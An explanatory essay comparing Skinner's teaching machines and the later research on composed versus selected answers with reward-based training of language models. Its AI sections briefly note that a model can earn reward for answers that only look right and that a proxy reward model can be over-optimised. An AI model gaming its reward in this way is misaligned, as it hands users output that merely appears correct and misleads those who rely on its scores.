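# Skinner's Teaching Machines and Reward-Based AI Training: Composing Answers versus Recognising Them

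## Teaching machines and reward-trained language models

A teaching machine is a device that presents a question, takes the student's answer and immediately shows whether it is right. The best-known examples came from B. F. Skinner, a Harvard psychologist who had trained rats and pigeons with food and set out in the 1950s to teach schoolchildren on the same principles. His method, which became known as programmed instruction, used a fixed sequence of short items, each requiring an answer that the student or the machine checked straight away. Each item, called a frame, was usually a sentence or two with a blank to fill. Skinner held that students must compose each answer rather than choose it from a list, and that every small step forward must bring a reward.

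AI companies now also train language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly by reward. The model writes an answer, a scoring program rates it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. One weakness of this method is that a model can get reward for an answer that only looks right, just as a student can get marks for such an answer without having learned the lesson. The comparison with teaching machines depends on how far AI reward signals reinforce work that is right and how far they reinforce output that merely looks right.

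### From Pressey's test-scorer to Skinner's wooden box

Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University, mainly wanted to save teachers the work of marking. He showed a prototype of an "automatic intelligence testing machine" in 1924. In a 1926 article quoted in Hack Education's *The Automatic Teacher* (2015), he argued that the burden of scoring the new objective tests called for "labor-saving devices". The student read a numbered multiple-choice item and pressed the key for an option. The device moved on to the next item after a right answer, but a wrong one added to an error count and the student had to keep pressing keys until they found the right one. Norman Crowder (1960) reports in *The "Tutor"* that five correct answers released a mint.

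Pressey noticed that a machine that marks an answer immediately also teaches, since the student learns of the mistake while still thinking about the question. But students only selected answers from the options supplied, and the device presented no lesson of its own, so they used it after being taught elsewhere. The machine sold poorly, and in 1932 Pressey announced that he was giving up the work.

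According to Watters in *The Engineered Student*, an excerpt from a history of teaching machines, Skinner got the idea when he visited his daughter's arithmetic lesson in the autumn of 1953. Quick children sat waiting, slow ones struggled, and nobody would get their marks until the next day. Within days he had built a wooden box that took arithmetic problems printed on cards. The child set a two-digit answer by moving two levers, and if it was right a light appeared through a hole in the card. A second model had sliders bearing the numbers 0 to 9. On another, the child set the answer and then tried to turn a knob, which stuck if the answer was wrong and otherwise turned freely and rang a bell. Even on these crude devices the child composed the answer, and since two digits allow a hundred settings, a blind guess was rarely right.

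In March 1954 Skinner took a machine to a conference in Pittsburgh and told the audience that properly shaping a child's mathematical behaviour would take about 25,000 "contingencies", a figure he later admitted was a guess. He argued that no teacher with a full classroom could supply that many, so teachers needed mechanical help.

### Reinforcement, contingency and shaping

The terms in that talk came from the animal laboratory. Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more likely to recur. A contingency is the rule that determines which behaviour, in which situation, brings the consequence. Shaping builds behaviour that the animal does not yet show.

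During the Second World War, Skinner tried to train pigeons to steer missiles, a project the military never put to use. According to *Functional equation modeling of adaptive operant-control systems via Matkowski fixed point theorem*, training began with a dot on a translucent screen, and the pigeons received food for behaviour that approximated what Skinner wanted. If the goal is a peck on the dot, a trainer who waits for one may have nothing to reward, because a bird new to the apparatus may never peck it. The trainer might instead start by giving food for any turn of the head towards the screen. Once the bird turns often, the trainer gives food only for a step towards the screen, later only for a peck anywhere on it, and finally only for a peck on the dot.

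The food is the reinforcement. The rule in force at a given moment is the contingency, and tightening that rule by stages is shaping, which textbooks call the differential reinforcement of successive approximations. It is differential because a head-turn that earned food an hour ago now earns none. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces the first use of the word "shaping" to Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals".

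Skinner thought this science set his machines apart from Pressey's, but others found the distinction hard to see. The journal editor Edwin Boring credited Skinner with inventing the teaching machine, and an Ohio State colleague of Pressey's protested. Boring printed a correction that mentioned important differences between the two men's devices, then admitted in a letter that he did not "fully understand the difference".

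Pressey was encouraging, but he also warned Skinner in a private letter. Students had learned very rapidly in repeated runs through his device, yet when he repeated some of the same material word for word a week later, in a slightly different context, very little of the learning remained. When he rephrased the test as well, almost nothing did. Pressey was writing from memory and gave no figures, so the letter is weak evidence, but it is still a very good description of what can go wrong when a learner gets good at the machine.

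### One turn of the disk machine

Skinner (1958) presented the mature design in *Teaching Machines*, published in the journal *Science*. He argued that a teaching machine should have students compose their responses, so that they recall answers and do not see plausible wrong ones. It should also present the material in steps so small that students can always take the next one.

Skinner kept the sliders for young children. The machine compared the child's setting with a coded answer and would not advance until the two matched. He thought this was too rigid for students from about junior high school upwards, because it dictated the exact form of the answer, so he built a machine for handwritten answers.

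That machine held a 12-inch disk with 30 frames printed on it in wedges. The student put the disk in and closed the lid, which stayed locked until the work was done. A window showed all but one corner of a single frame. A frame from Skinner's physics programme reads: "The higher the temperature of the filament the ---- the light emitted by it." The student wrote a word, such as "brighter", on a strip of paper beside the window and lifted a lever. This moved the word under a transparent cover, so the student could no longer change it, and uncovered the corner of the frame, where the correct response was printed.

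The student then compared the two. If they matched, the student pushed the lever sideways, which punched a hole next to the written answer and set the machine to skip that frame on the next round. If not, the student left the paper unpunched. Either way, returning the lever brought up a new frame. After 30 frames the disk went round again, stopping only at frames whose answers still had no hole. The assignment ended when the disk made a full turn without stopping.

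The machine could not read handwriting, so the student did the marking, and the hole recorded, in Skinner's words, "the fact that he called it correct". For the filament frame, Skinner's key allows both "brighter" and "stronger". A student who had written "whiter" had to decide alone whether that counted, and a student who wanted to leave early could have punched every hole. The children's slider machine allowed neither, so even within Skinner's own work, richer answers were checked less strictly.

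Programmes were long. To teach the spelling of "manufacture", Skinner used six frames, in which the pupil copied the word, picked out the parts it shares with "factory" and "manual", filled in missing letters, and finally wrote the whole word in a sentence. At that rate, four grades of spelling would need 20,000 to 25,000 frames. At Harvard, nearly 200 undergraduates worked through 48 disks, about 1,400 frames, in a room of ten machines, taking a median of fourteen and a half hours. Most reported learning more, in less time, than by ordinary study. Skinner did not test them on the material, so the trial recorded their opinions of the method but did not measure what they learned.

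### Crowder's rival design

Norman Crowder, working for a defence and industrial supplier in California, kept the multiple-choice question but changed what happened after the student answered. His "Tutor" projected pages from a film reel that could hold 10,000 images. Each page gave a short explanation and ended with a question. Each answer had its own code number, which the student typed to call up another page.

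Crowder gives an example from arithmetic. A student reads an explanation of the word "factor" and then chooses the product that results from using 3 as a factor twice. A student who chooses 9 reads why this is correct and gets a harder question. A student who chooses 6 reads that 6 comes from multiplying 2 by 3, then goes back to try again. Students can also choose "I don't understand", which has its own page. A bright student might see a third of the images, while a student with gaps could go through a long remedial sequence before returning.

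A wrong answer is therefore useful in Crowder's scheme because it selects the explanation, whereas in Skinner's it is mostly a sign that the author wrote a bad frame. Crowder complained that the order of Skinner's material hardly depended on the student's responses. *Computation in Linguistics* points out, however, that the techniques then available could branch only on multiple-choice answers, while a fixed sequence could take answers of any kind. To act on an answer, a machine must first recognise it, and in 1960 that meant using a code number. Publishers, meanwhile, dropped the hardware. *Programmed Instruction* describes a rush of programmed books, including a step-by-step grammar course called *English 2600*.

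### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training changes the weights in three broad phases.

The first stage, next-word prediction, uses by far the most text. The training program runs through an enormous body of existing writing, much of it from the web, and at every position adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model at this stage continuing the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies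 George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia, much as a web page might.

The next phase is instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the model now trains on questions followed by answers and is scored only on its predictions of the answer tokens. When asked for the capital of France, a model that has completed only the first phase may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if writing a quiz. After fine-tuning, it answers "Paris". InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 such examples, most of them written by people. Two years later, the Allen Institute for AI used about a million for its Tülu 3 model, most of them written by other language models.

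Neither phase depends on what the model itself would have written, but reinforcement learning does. The model receives a question and writes several answers, something scores them, and the weights shift so that whatever led to the high-scoring answers becomes more probable. Then the cycle repeats. Lambert illustrates the general idea with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and begins by switching the heater on and off at random. A language model starts from a much better position, because the earlier phases have already given it a fair chance of writing something that earns reward. In Skinner's terms, the scoring rule is a contingency and the score serves as reinforcement, although the "reward" is only a number in a calculation. The model usually gets one score for the entire answer, however long it is.

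A reward model is one source of that number. People (or sometimes AI systems) judge which of two answers to the same question is better, and engineers train a second network on those judgements until it can score answers that nobody has looked at. The method suits questions without a definite right answer. For example, one explanation of opportunity cost can be clearer, fuller or more helpful than another, even though there is no answer key. Training a language model to raise this score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score is only a proxy for what people would have said, and Lambert warns that training can optimise it too far. Engineers therefore usually add a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

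A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check instead. If the task is to sum all primes below 20, a short program can extract the final figure from the model's response, compare it with 77, and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write code that computes Fibonacci numbers, the check runs the code and tests, for instance, whether the tenth number is 55. Many different programs would pass, so the check doesn't need a reference program. This kind of check also doesn't examine the working, so a final answer of 77 gets the same reward, as Lambert notes, "regardless of how the model arrived at it".

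Real training runs combine these methods in different orders. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made verifiable rewards famous in January 2025, was trained first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then by imitation again on about 800,000 selected examples, and finally by reinforcement learning with both sources of reward. Its reinforcement learning took about 5 per cent as much computing time as the initial word prediction. The share has grown a good deal since. Several developers now train separate specialists by reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into a single model.

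The two systems differ most visibly in how difficult their problems should be. Skinner wanted frames that nearly every student would get right. In training with verifiable rewards, problems that the model always or never solves are useless, because all its attempts at them score the same and so don't show how to adjust the weights. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

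The table sets Skinner's disk machine beside the reinforcement-learning phase, where the likeness is closest.

| Part | Skinner's disk machine | Language model in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | A student, from junior high school to college | A network that has already trained on existing text and example answers |
| Answer | A word or phrase written into a blank | A whole response, sometimes thousands of tokens long |
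| Checker | The student, looking at the printed answer | A reward model, or an automatic check such as an answer key or a software test |
| Reward | Seeing the match; the frame then drops out of the next round | A number that steers the change in the weights |
| Step size | One small blank at a time, which nearly everyone fills correctly | Usually one score for the whole response, often on problems that the model sometimes fails |
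| Feedback | The correct answer, as soon as the student lifts the lever | The score, usually without the correct answer |

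## Why Skinner wanted students to compose their answers

Skinner argued for composed answers in one paragraph of his 1958 article. He wanted students to recall answers, or in his words, "to make a response as well as see that it is right". He also argued that effective multiple-choice questions need plausible wrong options, which strengthen behaviour the teacher does not want. He accepted that a machine can score selected answers much more easily than composed ones, but judged that "these and other considerations" outweighed the convenience. He did not name the other considerations, and he based his claims on his theory of behaviour, without citing any experiments.

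### Selecting as a different behaviour

In Skinner's theory, knowledge is a repertoire of behaviour, meaning the things a person does, including what they say, on the right occasions. Teaching means bringing about new behaviour and making it likely to occur when it should. A reward strengthens only behaviour that has occurred, so a teacher who wants students to say a word must first get them to say it.

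A sample question from Pressey's 1926 article, reproduced by Hack Education, shows how this applies to multiple choice. Students choose which colony James Oglethorpe founded to help the poor debtors of England: Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland or Georgia. A student who presses key 4 gets credit for pressing that key while looking at the list. If someone asks the same question a month later without the list, the student has to come up with the word "Georgia", which the student never did on the machine and so was never rewarded for. The student may have thought "Georgia" before looking at the options, but the machine neither requires nor detects this.

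The question works as a test only because a half-informed student might think Maryland is the right answer. If the wrong options were Bulgaria and Egypt, everyone would pass. Skinner thought plausible wrong answers like Maryland were "out of place in the delicate process" of shaping behavior.

This second claim is harder to derive from his theory. A student who reads "Maryland" and rejects it has not given that answer and is not rewarded for it, while a student who wrongly presses key 3 gets an error on the counter. Neither looks like reinforcement. Perhaps Skinner would have replied that reading a word is a weak verbal response, since his spelling lessons begin with copying from a text. He did not make this argument explicitly, and whether students retain the wrong options they read is in any case a question for experiments.

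Students can also fill in a blank wrongly, so Skinner worded his frames to prevent likely mistakes. In one frame of his physics programme, students read that the sun is very bright and very hot, then complete the sentence "It is a powerful ---- source of light." The answer he wanted was "incandescent". He explained that without the word "powerful", the two uses of "very" would lead many students to write "strong". Adding "powerful" makes "strong" redundant, which removes the likeliest mistake without showing it to students, whereas a multiple-choice question would print that mistake as an option.

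Skinner's preference for composed answers made scoring harder. The slider machine checked answers rigidly, and the disk machine relied on students to mark their own. A keypress is about the easiest answer to check, but Skinner thought that ease of checking should not determine which behaviour gets rewarded. Anyone who designs a reward system faces the same temptation to reward output that is easy to check, even though it is often not quite what the designer wants.

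### Six frames for one word

One example of how Skinner meant composing to work is his lesson on spelling "manufacture", in which pupils of about eight to ten set the letters with sliders.

| Frame | What the pupil sees | What the pupil supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The word in bold, a definition, and a sentence about chair factories | The whole word, copied |
| 2 | A note that part of the word is like part of "factory" | "fact", picked out and copied |
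| 3 | A note that part of the word is like part of "manual" | "manu", picked out and copied |
| 4 | The word with two gaps, and a hint that the same letter fills both | One of the word's two repeated letters |
| 5 | The word with two other gaps, and the same hint | The other repeated letter |
| 6 | The sentence about chair factories, with the word missing | The whole word, with no letters to copy |

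The first frame needs no knowledge. In the second and third, the pupil still copies but has to find the part that two words share. Skinner hoped the pupil would learn these roots as separate pieces of behaviour and use them to spell other words. In the fourth frame, the pupil fills in letters without copying them for the first time. The hint there also guards against errors because a wrong letter appears twice, so a pupil who tries "e" for the missing "a" gets "menufecture". By the sixth frame, the pupil has written or completed the word five times. Skinner expected even a poor student to get it right, probably without having made a mistake along the way.

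A multiple-choice version would have had to show misspellings, perhaps "manafacture" and "manufactor", to a child who does not yet know which spelling is right. Spelling is probably the subject where Skinner's worry about wrong options is easiest to share.

The lesson also shows that composing an answer differs from recalling it. The pupil composes six answers, but the early ones are copies and the middle ones rely on a hint. Only the last requires the whole word, and the pupil has seen most of it moments before. Skinner generally removed help gradually, a method he called "vanishing" and later writers call fading. To teach four lines of verse, he left out a few unimportant letters, then more at each return to the line, until after 20 to 24 frames the student could write all four lines with nothing to copy.

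Skinner dealt with the short delay by bringing material back. In the physics programme, three frames mention 800 degrees Celsius, the temperature at which objects begin to glow. After two more frames, the student has to supply the number. Skinner also scattered the terms from one set of frames through later sets.

Skinner wanted children to reach 9 × 7 = 63 by using principles, such as the rule that nine times a number is ten times the number minus the number itself, rather than recite it like a line of poetry. Pupils also saw each sum in several forms, filling in the total in one frame, one of the numbers in another and the plus sign in a third. But the machine checked only the finished answer, so it could not distinguish a child who had worked out 63 from one who had memorised it.

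### When choosing is the skill

Skinner wanted students to make a response "as well as" see that it was right. The disk machine required both. Students wrote an answer and then had to recognise whether it matched the printed one. Skinner objected to recognition only when it was all that the student did.

The order matters because composing an answer shows less about what the student knows once the printed answer is in view. Skinner had students repeat every frame they had missed because, he noted, a machine that tells a student an answer is wrong also "tells him what is right". On the next round, the student may just be writing down a word read a few minutes earlier.

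Skinner's own circle did not require every learner to compose answers. James Holland, who helped to write the disks for the Harvard course, described in a 1960 paper machines on which preschool children and pigeons select from what is in front of them. Small children and pigeons cannot write, but the better reason for having them select is that selecting can be the skill being taught. If the trainer wants them to tell one shape from another, the theory recommends rewarding them for picking the right shape. The same applies to adults who are learning to spot a faulty weld. The demand for composed answers therefore holds for people who will later have to produce something unaided, which covers a great deal of schoolwork but not all of it.

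### Do students remember the wrong options?

Skinner's claim about wrong options turned out to be partly right. In *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, Roediger and Marsh (2005) gave people multiple-choice questions and later a general-knowledge test that supplied no options. Overall, people answered considerably more of the final questions correctly if they had already seen the facts in multiple-choice form. But the more wrong options they had read, the smaller this benefit was, and the more often they gave one of those options as their answer. The experimenters had warned them not to guess, so presumably they often believed these wrong answers.

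Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, tested people again after a week and found that the benefit and the harm of multiple-choice testing had both shrunk but not disappeared. Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger, in *Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions*, used retired questions from American college-entrance tests and found the benefit in all three of their experiments but the harm only in some.

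Feedback makes the largest difference. In *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, James and Storm (2025) had undergraduates read passages about Joan of Arc and Machu Picchu and judge statements true or false, which meant choosing between two given answers. One false statement was that Joan took a vow of silence. In the passage, she took a vow of chastity. After a short puzzle, the students completed sentences such as "Joan of Arc took a vow of" with a word of their own, and the researchers counted how often they supplied the false detail.

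The three experiments had 128, 140 and 140 students. In the first, students got no feedback on their true-or-false answers. In the second, they learned only whether each statement was true or false. In the third, they also read the correct fact.

| Feedback on each statement | False detail supplied, if the statement came after reading | False detail supplied, if the statement came before reading | False detail supplied for facts never tested |
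|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 13% | 3% |
| "True" or "false" only | 15% | 8% | 2 to 3% |
| "True" or "false" plus the correct fact | 4% | 2% | 2% |

These are separate experiments, and the later ones ran mostly or wholly online, so the gap between 19 and 15 per cent may not mean much. The fall to 4 per cent is too large to dismiss that way. It also makes sense, because a student who learns only that the vow was not one of silence still doesn't know what it was.

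Showing students the correct fact as feedback also helped them learn from false statements. Without feedback, students later recalled the right answer for 50 per cent of the facts they had seen in a false version, barely more than the 46 per cent for facts that had not been on the test. With feedback, the figures were 74 and 52 per cent, and students did equally well on facts they had first seen in false and true versions.

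Butler and Roediger had reached a similar result with ordinary multiple-choice questions in *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008). Their subjects studied passages and then took a test with immediate feedback, delayed feedback or none. On a later test without options, subjects who had received either kind of feedback gave more correct answers and fewer of the wrong options from the first test.

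This weakens Skinner's objection, because he insisted on showing students the right answer anyway. A multiple-choice machine that did the same would remove most of the harm he worried about. His insistence on easy steps weakens the objection further. In *When additional multiple-choice lures aid versus hinder later memory*, a 2006 paper by Butler and colleagues, extra wrong options improved later recall of word lists, where people had scored almost perfectly on the first test. Extra wrong options worsened later recall of facts from prose, where first scores were lower. Wrong options seem to do harm mainly when people choose them, and Skinner wanted steps so small that hardly anyone would.

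The mechanism doesn't look much like Skinner's, either. Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007), reviewing this research, attribute the persistence of wrong options to faulty reasoning rather than to increased familiarity from reading them. On this account, students reason their way to a wrong answer and then remember it.

*Optimizing multiple-choice tests as tools for learning* (Little and Bjork, 2014) comes closest to testing the word "plausible" in Skinner's claim. Students read a passage about the solar system and then had to say which outer planet astronomers found by mathematical prediction (Neptune). Some chose among Neptune, Uranus and Saturn, which are all outer planets, and others among Neptune and two obviously wrong options, Mercury and Mars. On a later test without options, they had to name the planet that spins on its side (Uranus). Students were more likely to recall "Uranus"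 if they had previously rejected it as a plausible answer than if it had been an implausible one. But "Saturn" did not turn up more often as a wrong answer to this question, as it should have if considering plausible options strengthened them indiscriminately, which Skinner's wording suggests.

The result held in two experiments, one with feedback and one without. But the first had only 28 students, a small sample for showing that there is no difference. The researchers also counted mistakes on new, related questions, so the finding does not rule out that a student who wrongly chose Saturn on the original question would choose it again.

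Their explanation also bears on Skinner's first claim. To decide between Neptune and Uranus, a student has to remember something about each, and composed answers are supposed to be the ones that require remembering. In earlier work, Little, Bjork and colleagues (2012), in *Multiple-Choice Tests Exonerated, at Least of Some Charges*, had students practise questions such as which geyser in Yellowstone is the tallest. Students who practised without options later did worse on related questions, such as which geyser is the oldest, than on material they had not practised at all. Those who had chosen from a list of geysers did no worse, and if anything slightly better. How the two formats compare on the practised questions themselves is a separate question with a much older literature. But choosing from a list can clearly require recall too, and how much it requires depends on how the options are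 worded.

### Pressey's and Crowder's replies

Pressey's machine already had one answer to the worry about wrong options, because it held each question until the student pressed the right key. A student who first picked Maryland would finish on Georgia. This is less than being told the fact outright, but it supplies the correct answer, which the students who saw only "true" or "false" were missing. A student could abuse the machine by pressing the keys in order, which takes four presses at most. The error count would show this, and Pressey thought that counting repeated mistakes made the score more informative.

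Skinner conceded that a self-testing machine "does, indeed, teach", by confirming correct responses and by weakening ones that students should not have acquired. If so, a plausible wrong option can be useful, because it lets a mistaken student make the mistake and unlearn it. This is consistent with his argument against wrong options if they are bad for beginners, whose behaviour is still taking shape, but good for students who have already learned errors.

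James and Storm's figures do not support even that compromise very well. Students who judged false statements before reading the passage later repeated fewer of them than students who judged them after reading it. The passage may have corrected the first group's mistakes, but the researchers also suggest that people are more suspicious of what they read in a test when they know they have not yet studied the subject.

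Pressey was not persuaded by Skinner's approach. In his 1963 paper "Teaching machine (and learning theory) crisis", he wrote that "Much seems very wrong about current attempts at auto-instruction". The title refers to a crisis in learning theory as well as in teaching machines.

Crowder's reply was about communication. *The "Tutor"* defines a teaching machine as a device that recognises what kind of answer a student has given and responds accordingly. Whoever writes a question must therefore work out in advance "what errors of logic or comprehension the student may make" and offer those errors as options. Students usually hold their mistaken beliefs before they use the machine, and leaving those beliefs off the list does not remove them. The explanation after each wrong choice is also more informative feedback than any given in the experiments on wrong options. Crowder was confident, though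 he gave no figures, that students who guessed would not get far, because they would soon reach material they could not follow and the machine would send them back.

A list of answers can catch only the errors its author thought of. In Skinner's disk machine, students wrote their answers on paper strips, which went back to the author, who could see which frames produced strange answers. Skinner reported that one or two revisions based on a few dozen students' responses brought a great improvement. This is a good argument for having students compose answers, perhaps better than the one about plausible errors, but he made it elsewhere in the article and never listed it among his reasons.

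Skinner also hoped machines would teach students to "refuse the easy but wrong solution", which he counted as part of effective thinking. A programme that hardly ever lets students think of an easy wrong solution seems a poor place to practise refusing one, whereas Crowder's machine offered one on nearly every page.

In his strongest example, the Tutor trained air force technicians to find faults in the bomb-navigation systems of B-47 and B-52 bombers. It showed a diagram of the faulty equipment, the symptoms, and a list of possible tests and repairs. Even a choice that was only inefficient brought up a detailed explanation. Isolating a fault usually took five to ten tests. Much of this job consists of choosing well among known procedures, so selecting from a list is close to what the air force needed. But the list supplied the possible tests, whereas a technician standing in front of a real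 aircraft has to think of the next test before choosing it.

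## What happened when students composed, selected or only read

Researchers could easily test Skinner's preference for composed answers by preparing two or three versions of one programme, giving each to a different group of students and seeing which group learned most. Dozens did this from 1959 onwards, and their results conflict, partly because they made different comparisons. Some compared writing an answer with choosing it from a list. Others compared writing it with only thinking it, or with reading a sentence that had no gap to fill.

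Skinner wanted students to write their answers so that they would recall them. But a student who only thinks "brighter" in the frame about the hot filament has recalled the word too. If writing works better than thinking, recall alone cannot be the reason. A student who reads the finished sentence neither recalls nor writes the word, and usually gets no feedback because there is no answer to check. If students who write do better than students who read, the cause could be the recall, the writing, the feedback or the extra time spent on the material.

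### Writing an answer or choosing one

In one of the first experiments, reported in Coulson and Silberman's *Results of Initial Experiment in Automated Teaching*, 80 junior-college students in eight groups of ten learned from simulated teaching machines that the experimenters worked by hand. Some students wrote their answers and others chose from options. The groups also differed in the size of the steps and in whether the lesson branched. On tests straight afterwards and three weeks later, overall scores did not differ significantly between students who wrote and students who chose, and choosing took less time. But students who wrote their answers and followed a fixed sequence, Skinner's own combination, did especially well.

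Amato (1963) reviewed many of these early experiments in *A Comparative Study of Programmed Instruction and Video-Taped Lectures in Public Speaking* before running another. According to Amato, Coulson and Silberman's students who composed answers in the fixed sequence had an advantage on a test that required written answers.

Fry's experiment shows more clearly how the type of test affects the result. Fry taught Spanish words and phrases to 150 ninth-graders and tested them immediately and again two days later. Half the questions on each test were multiple-choice and half required a written answer. Nearly everyone came close to full marks on the multiple-choice half, so the two groups looked the same. On the written half, pupils who had practised by writing did significantly better. This is not very surprising, since a pupil who can pick *ventana* from four Spanish words as the translation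 of "window" may still be unable to write it. Practising by writing also took significantly longer when pupils worked at their own pace, so it would have looked like a waste of time if Fry had used only multiple-choice questions.

In three experiments by other researchers, students who wrote their answers took longer than those who chose them and generally scored no higher. Evans, Glaser and Homme taught symbolic logic to 60 college students with a 72-frame programme and found no advantage for writing answers, either immediately or a week later. Roe and colleagues got the same result with 192 frames on elementary probability. Pupils at a secondary school in Malawi used four biology programmes covering different kinds of learning, such as forming verbal associations and telling several things apart. Answer format made no significant difference to their final scores for any kind of learning,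 and a later retention test showed only a few scattered differences.

The kind of word students have to supply may explain some of this. *Using Computer Delivery to Examine Interactive and Non-Interactive Response Modes* (Wong, 1993) describes a 1965 experiment in which Williams taught 108 sixth-graders about animals with a 120-frame programme. Half of the 32 test questions were multiple-choice. Pupils who had written their answers did better only on technical terms, averaging 1.31 more correct answers. A child who already uses the word "lungs" probably gains little from writing it down, but has to learn a word like "thorax" from scratch.

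Classroom clickers, handheld devices on which students press a button to answer a question on a screen, are a modern version of Pressey's keys. Knapp and Desrochers (2009), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Instructional Effectiveness of a Student Response System*, compared clickers with writing answers on cards. Their 84 psychology students watched a video of about 20 minutes. Three of the four groups watched one about sensation and perception, which the experimenters stopped roughly once a minute to show a statement of a key point. One group used clickers to fill a gap in the statement from ten options. Another wrote the missing words on a card. The third saw the complete statement with the key words in bold. The fourth group watched a video on a different topic without interruption.

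On a multiple-choice test straight afterwards, the clicker group averaged 64 per cent, the group that only read the statements 56 per cent, and the group that watched the other video 41 per cent. The students who wrote their answers did about as well as the clicker group, so the format of the answer made no measurable difference. Answering questions raised scores by about eight percentage points compared with only reading.

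Knapp and Desrochers also calculated a "learning gain", the number of items that a student got wrong during the lesson but right on the test. The writers gained 14.0 items on average and the clicker group 7.5. But the writers had many more mistakes to correct, since they had answered only 32 per cent of the questions correctly during the lesson, compared with 63 per cent for the clicker group. Their error rate was about 1.8 times as high and their gain about 1.9 times as large, which is roughly what one would expect if both groups corrected the same share of their mistakes. The measure therefore provides very little evidence about which format teaches better, and the researchers themselves suggest that the difference may be an artefact.

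The students who wrote their answers also had to copy out each correct answer after seeing it, which the clicker group did not. Even with this extra practice, they scored about the same as the clicker group on the test. Two weeks later, all four groups did about equally well on eight related questions in a course exam, including the students who had watched the wrong video, presumably because the course had covered the topic by then. Skinner intended lessons to produce far fewer errors than this one, in which students got two thirds of their written answers wrong.

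### Writing the answer or only thinking it

If composing helps because students have to recall the answer, they should not need to write it down. Some of the early results fit this idea. In Evans, Glaser and Homme's study of a programme on the fundamentals of music, students who only thought of their answers finished sooner than those who wrote them and scored slightly but not significantly higher.

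Other researchers found that writing helped. Cummings and Goldstein gave 63 college students a 119-frame programme on diagnosing heart attacks. Those who wrote their answers scored higher than those who only thought of them, both immediately and ten days later. The difference was larger on the pictorial part of the tests than on the verbal part, perhaps because it is easier to say a word in one's head than to imagine a picture accurately. But the students who wrote took 99 minutes on average, and the others took 50.

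In the largest of these experiments, Cartier taught 1,957 air force cadets the principles of missile guidance with a 305-frame programme. According to Wong, 65 per cent of the cadets who wrote their answers scored at least 80 per cent on the test, compared with 36 per cent of those who only thought of them. Ten weeks later the advantage had disappeared. The programme was homework, so nobody could tell whether a cadet was thinking of the answer or just turning the page. Cartier's result may therefore reflect how many cadets did the work more than what writing adds for those who do it.

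In any comparison of written and silent answers, the experimenter can check the written ones but has to take the silent ones on trust. The psychologist Raymond Kulhavy pointed out in 1977 that students using printed programmes often read the answer before the question. In some experiments, the instructions did not even ask the silent students to think of an answer. Keislar and McNeil used 432 frames to teach molecular theory to primary-school children. One group pressed a button to choose a picture, while the "silent" group only watched each frame for five seconds before the machine moved on. The two groups learned about the same amount. Reviewers usually count this experiment as a comparison of open and silent answering, but it compared choosing with watching, so it provides very little evidence about silent recall.

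*Programming Method and Response Mode in a Visual-Oral Task* reports research from 1961 to 1963 in which students learned to identify and pronounce phonetic symbols by answering either openly or silently. The only statistically significant difference was that students who had answered openly remembered more on a test that required spoken answers. As with Fry's Spanish lessons, practising a response helped when the test required that same response.

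Touq and Mukattash had more consistent results with people learning English. Those who wrote their answers did better than those who only thought them, both immediately and four weeks later. However, the researchers were cautious about the finding because many of the learners already knew some English, and they had to judge how much from unreliable school grades.

Motivation may also make a difference. Schwier and Misanchuk compared visible and silent answering in computer lessons, and found that requiring visible answers worked best for learners who felt they needed the training. Learners who felt little need for it learned similar amounts either way. This may seem surprising, since requiring visible answers might be expected to help mainly people who would otherwise not bother to answer.

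### Answering or reading

The most awkward results for Skinner came from students who only read the same frames with the answers already filled in. By 1963, six experiments in Amato's review had compared this with composing answers. In four, the groups learned about the same amount, and in all six the readers took less time.

In an experiment of this kind at IBM, Hartman, Morrison and Carlson gave 493 customer trainees a 1,500-frame programme on operating the company's machines. Readers and writers got similar scores, but individual results varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Tobias and Weiner taught binary numbers to 62 undergraduates and found no difference between writing, thinking and reading, immediately or six weeks later. Gropper and Lumsdaine taught body chemistry by television to 150 high-school students, some of whom completed sentences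 on a worksheet while others read the completed sentences on the screen. They too found no difference, even after two weeks.

Wittrock's experiment with 80 first-graders was more encouraging for Skinner. One group said the missing words aloud during a recorded lesson on molecules, and the other heard the same lesson without pauses. The lessons took 165 minutes with answers and 120 without. Saying the words was more effective for children with a below-average mental age than for the others, but a year later the effect of answering no longer depended on mental age.

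Goldbeck and Campbell (1962) suspected that the difficulty of the question mattered. They gave 63 junior-high-school students 35 frames of unrelated facts about history and geography, in easy, intermediate and difficult versions. The students wrote the answers, answered in their heads, or read complete sentences with the key word underlined. On the easy version, writing was a disadvantage. On the intermediate version, the writers averaged 4 more correct answers than the readers and 8.4 more than those who answered in their heads. On the difficult version, there was no real difference.

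This pattern makes some sense. Filling in a frame that is too easy may distract the student from the fact it contains, and a student who cannot complete a hard frame ends up reading the answer afterwards. Only a frame of moderate difficulty makes the student recall something they might otherwise have forgotten. But each of the three conditions had few students, and the researchers' next experiment had a different result. With a connected 32-frame programme about light, the groups did not differ significantly on an immediate test, and the readers did best ten weeks later.

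Krumboltz and Weisman found almost the reverse. Their 177-frame programme taught people how to interpret educational tests. Writers, thinkers and readers did equally well at first, but two weeks later the writers did best on a 50-question sentence-completion test. Writing had taken only about 10 per cent longer. It is hard to say why a delay favoured writers in this experiment and readers in the other. Cartier's cadets had lost the whole benefit of writing after ten weeks, but that result does not explain the difference.

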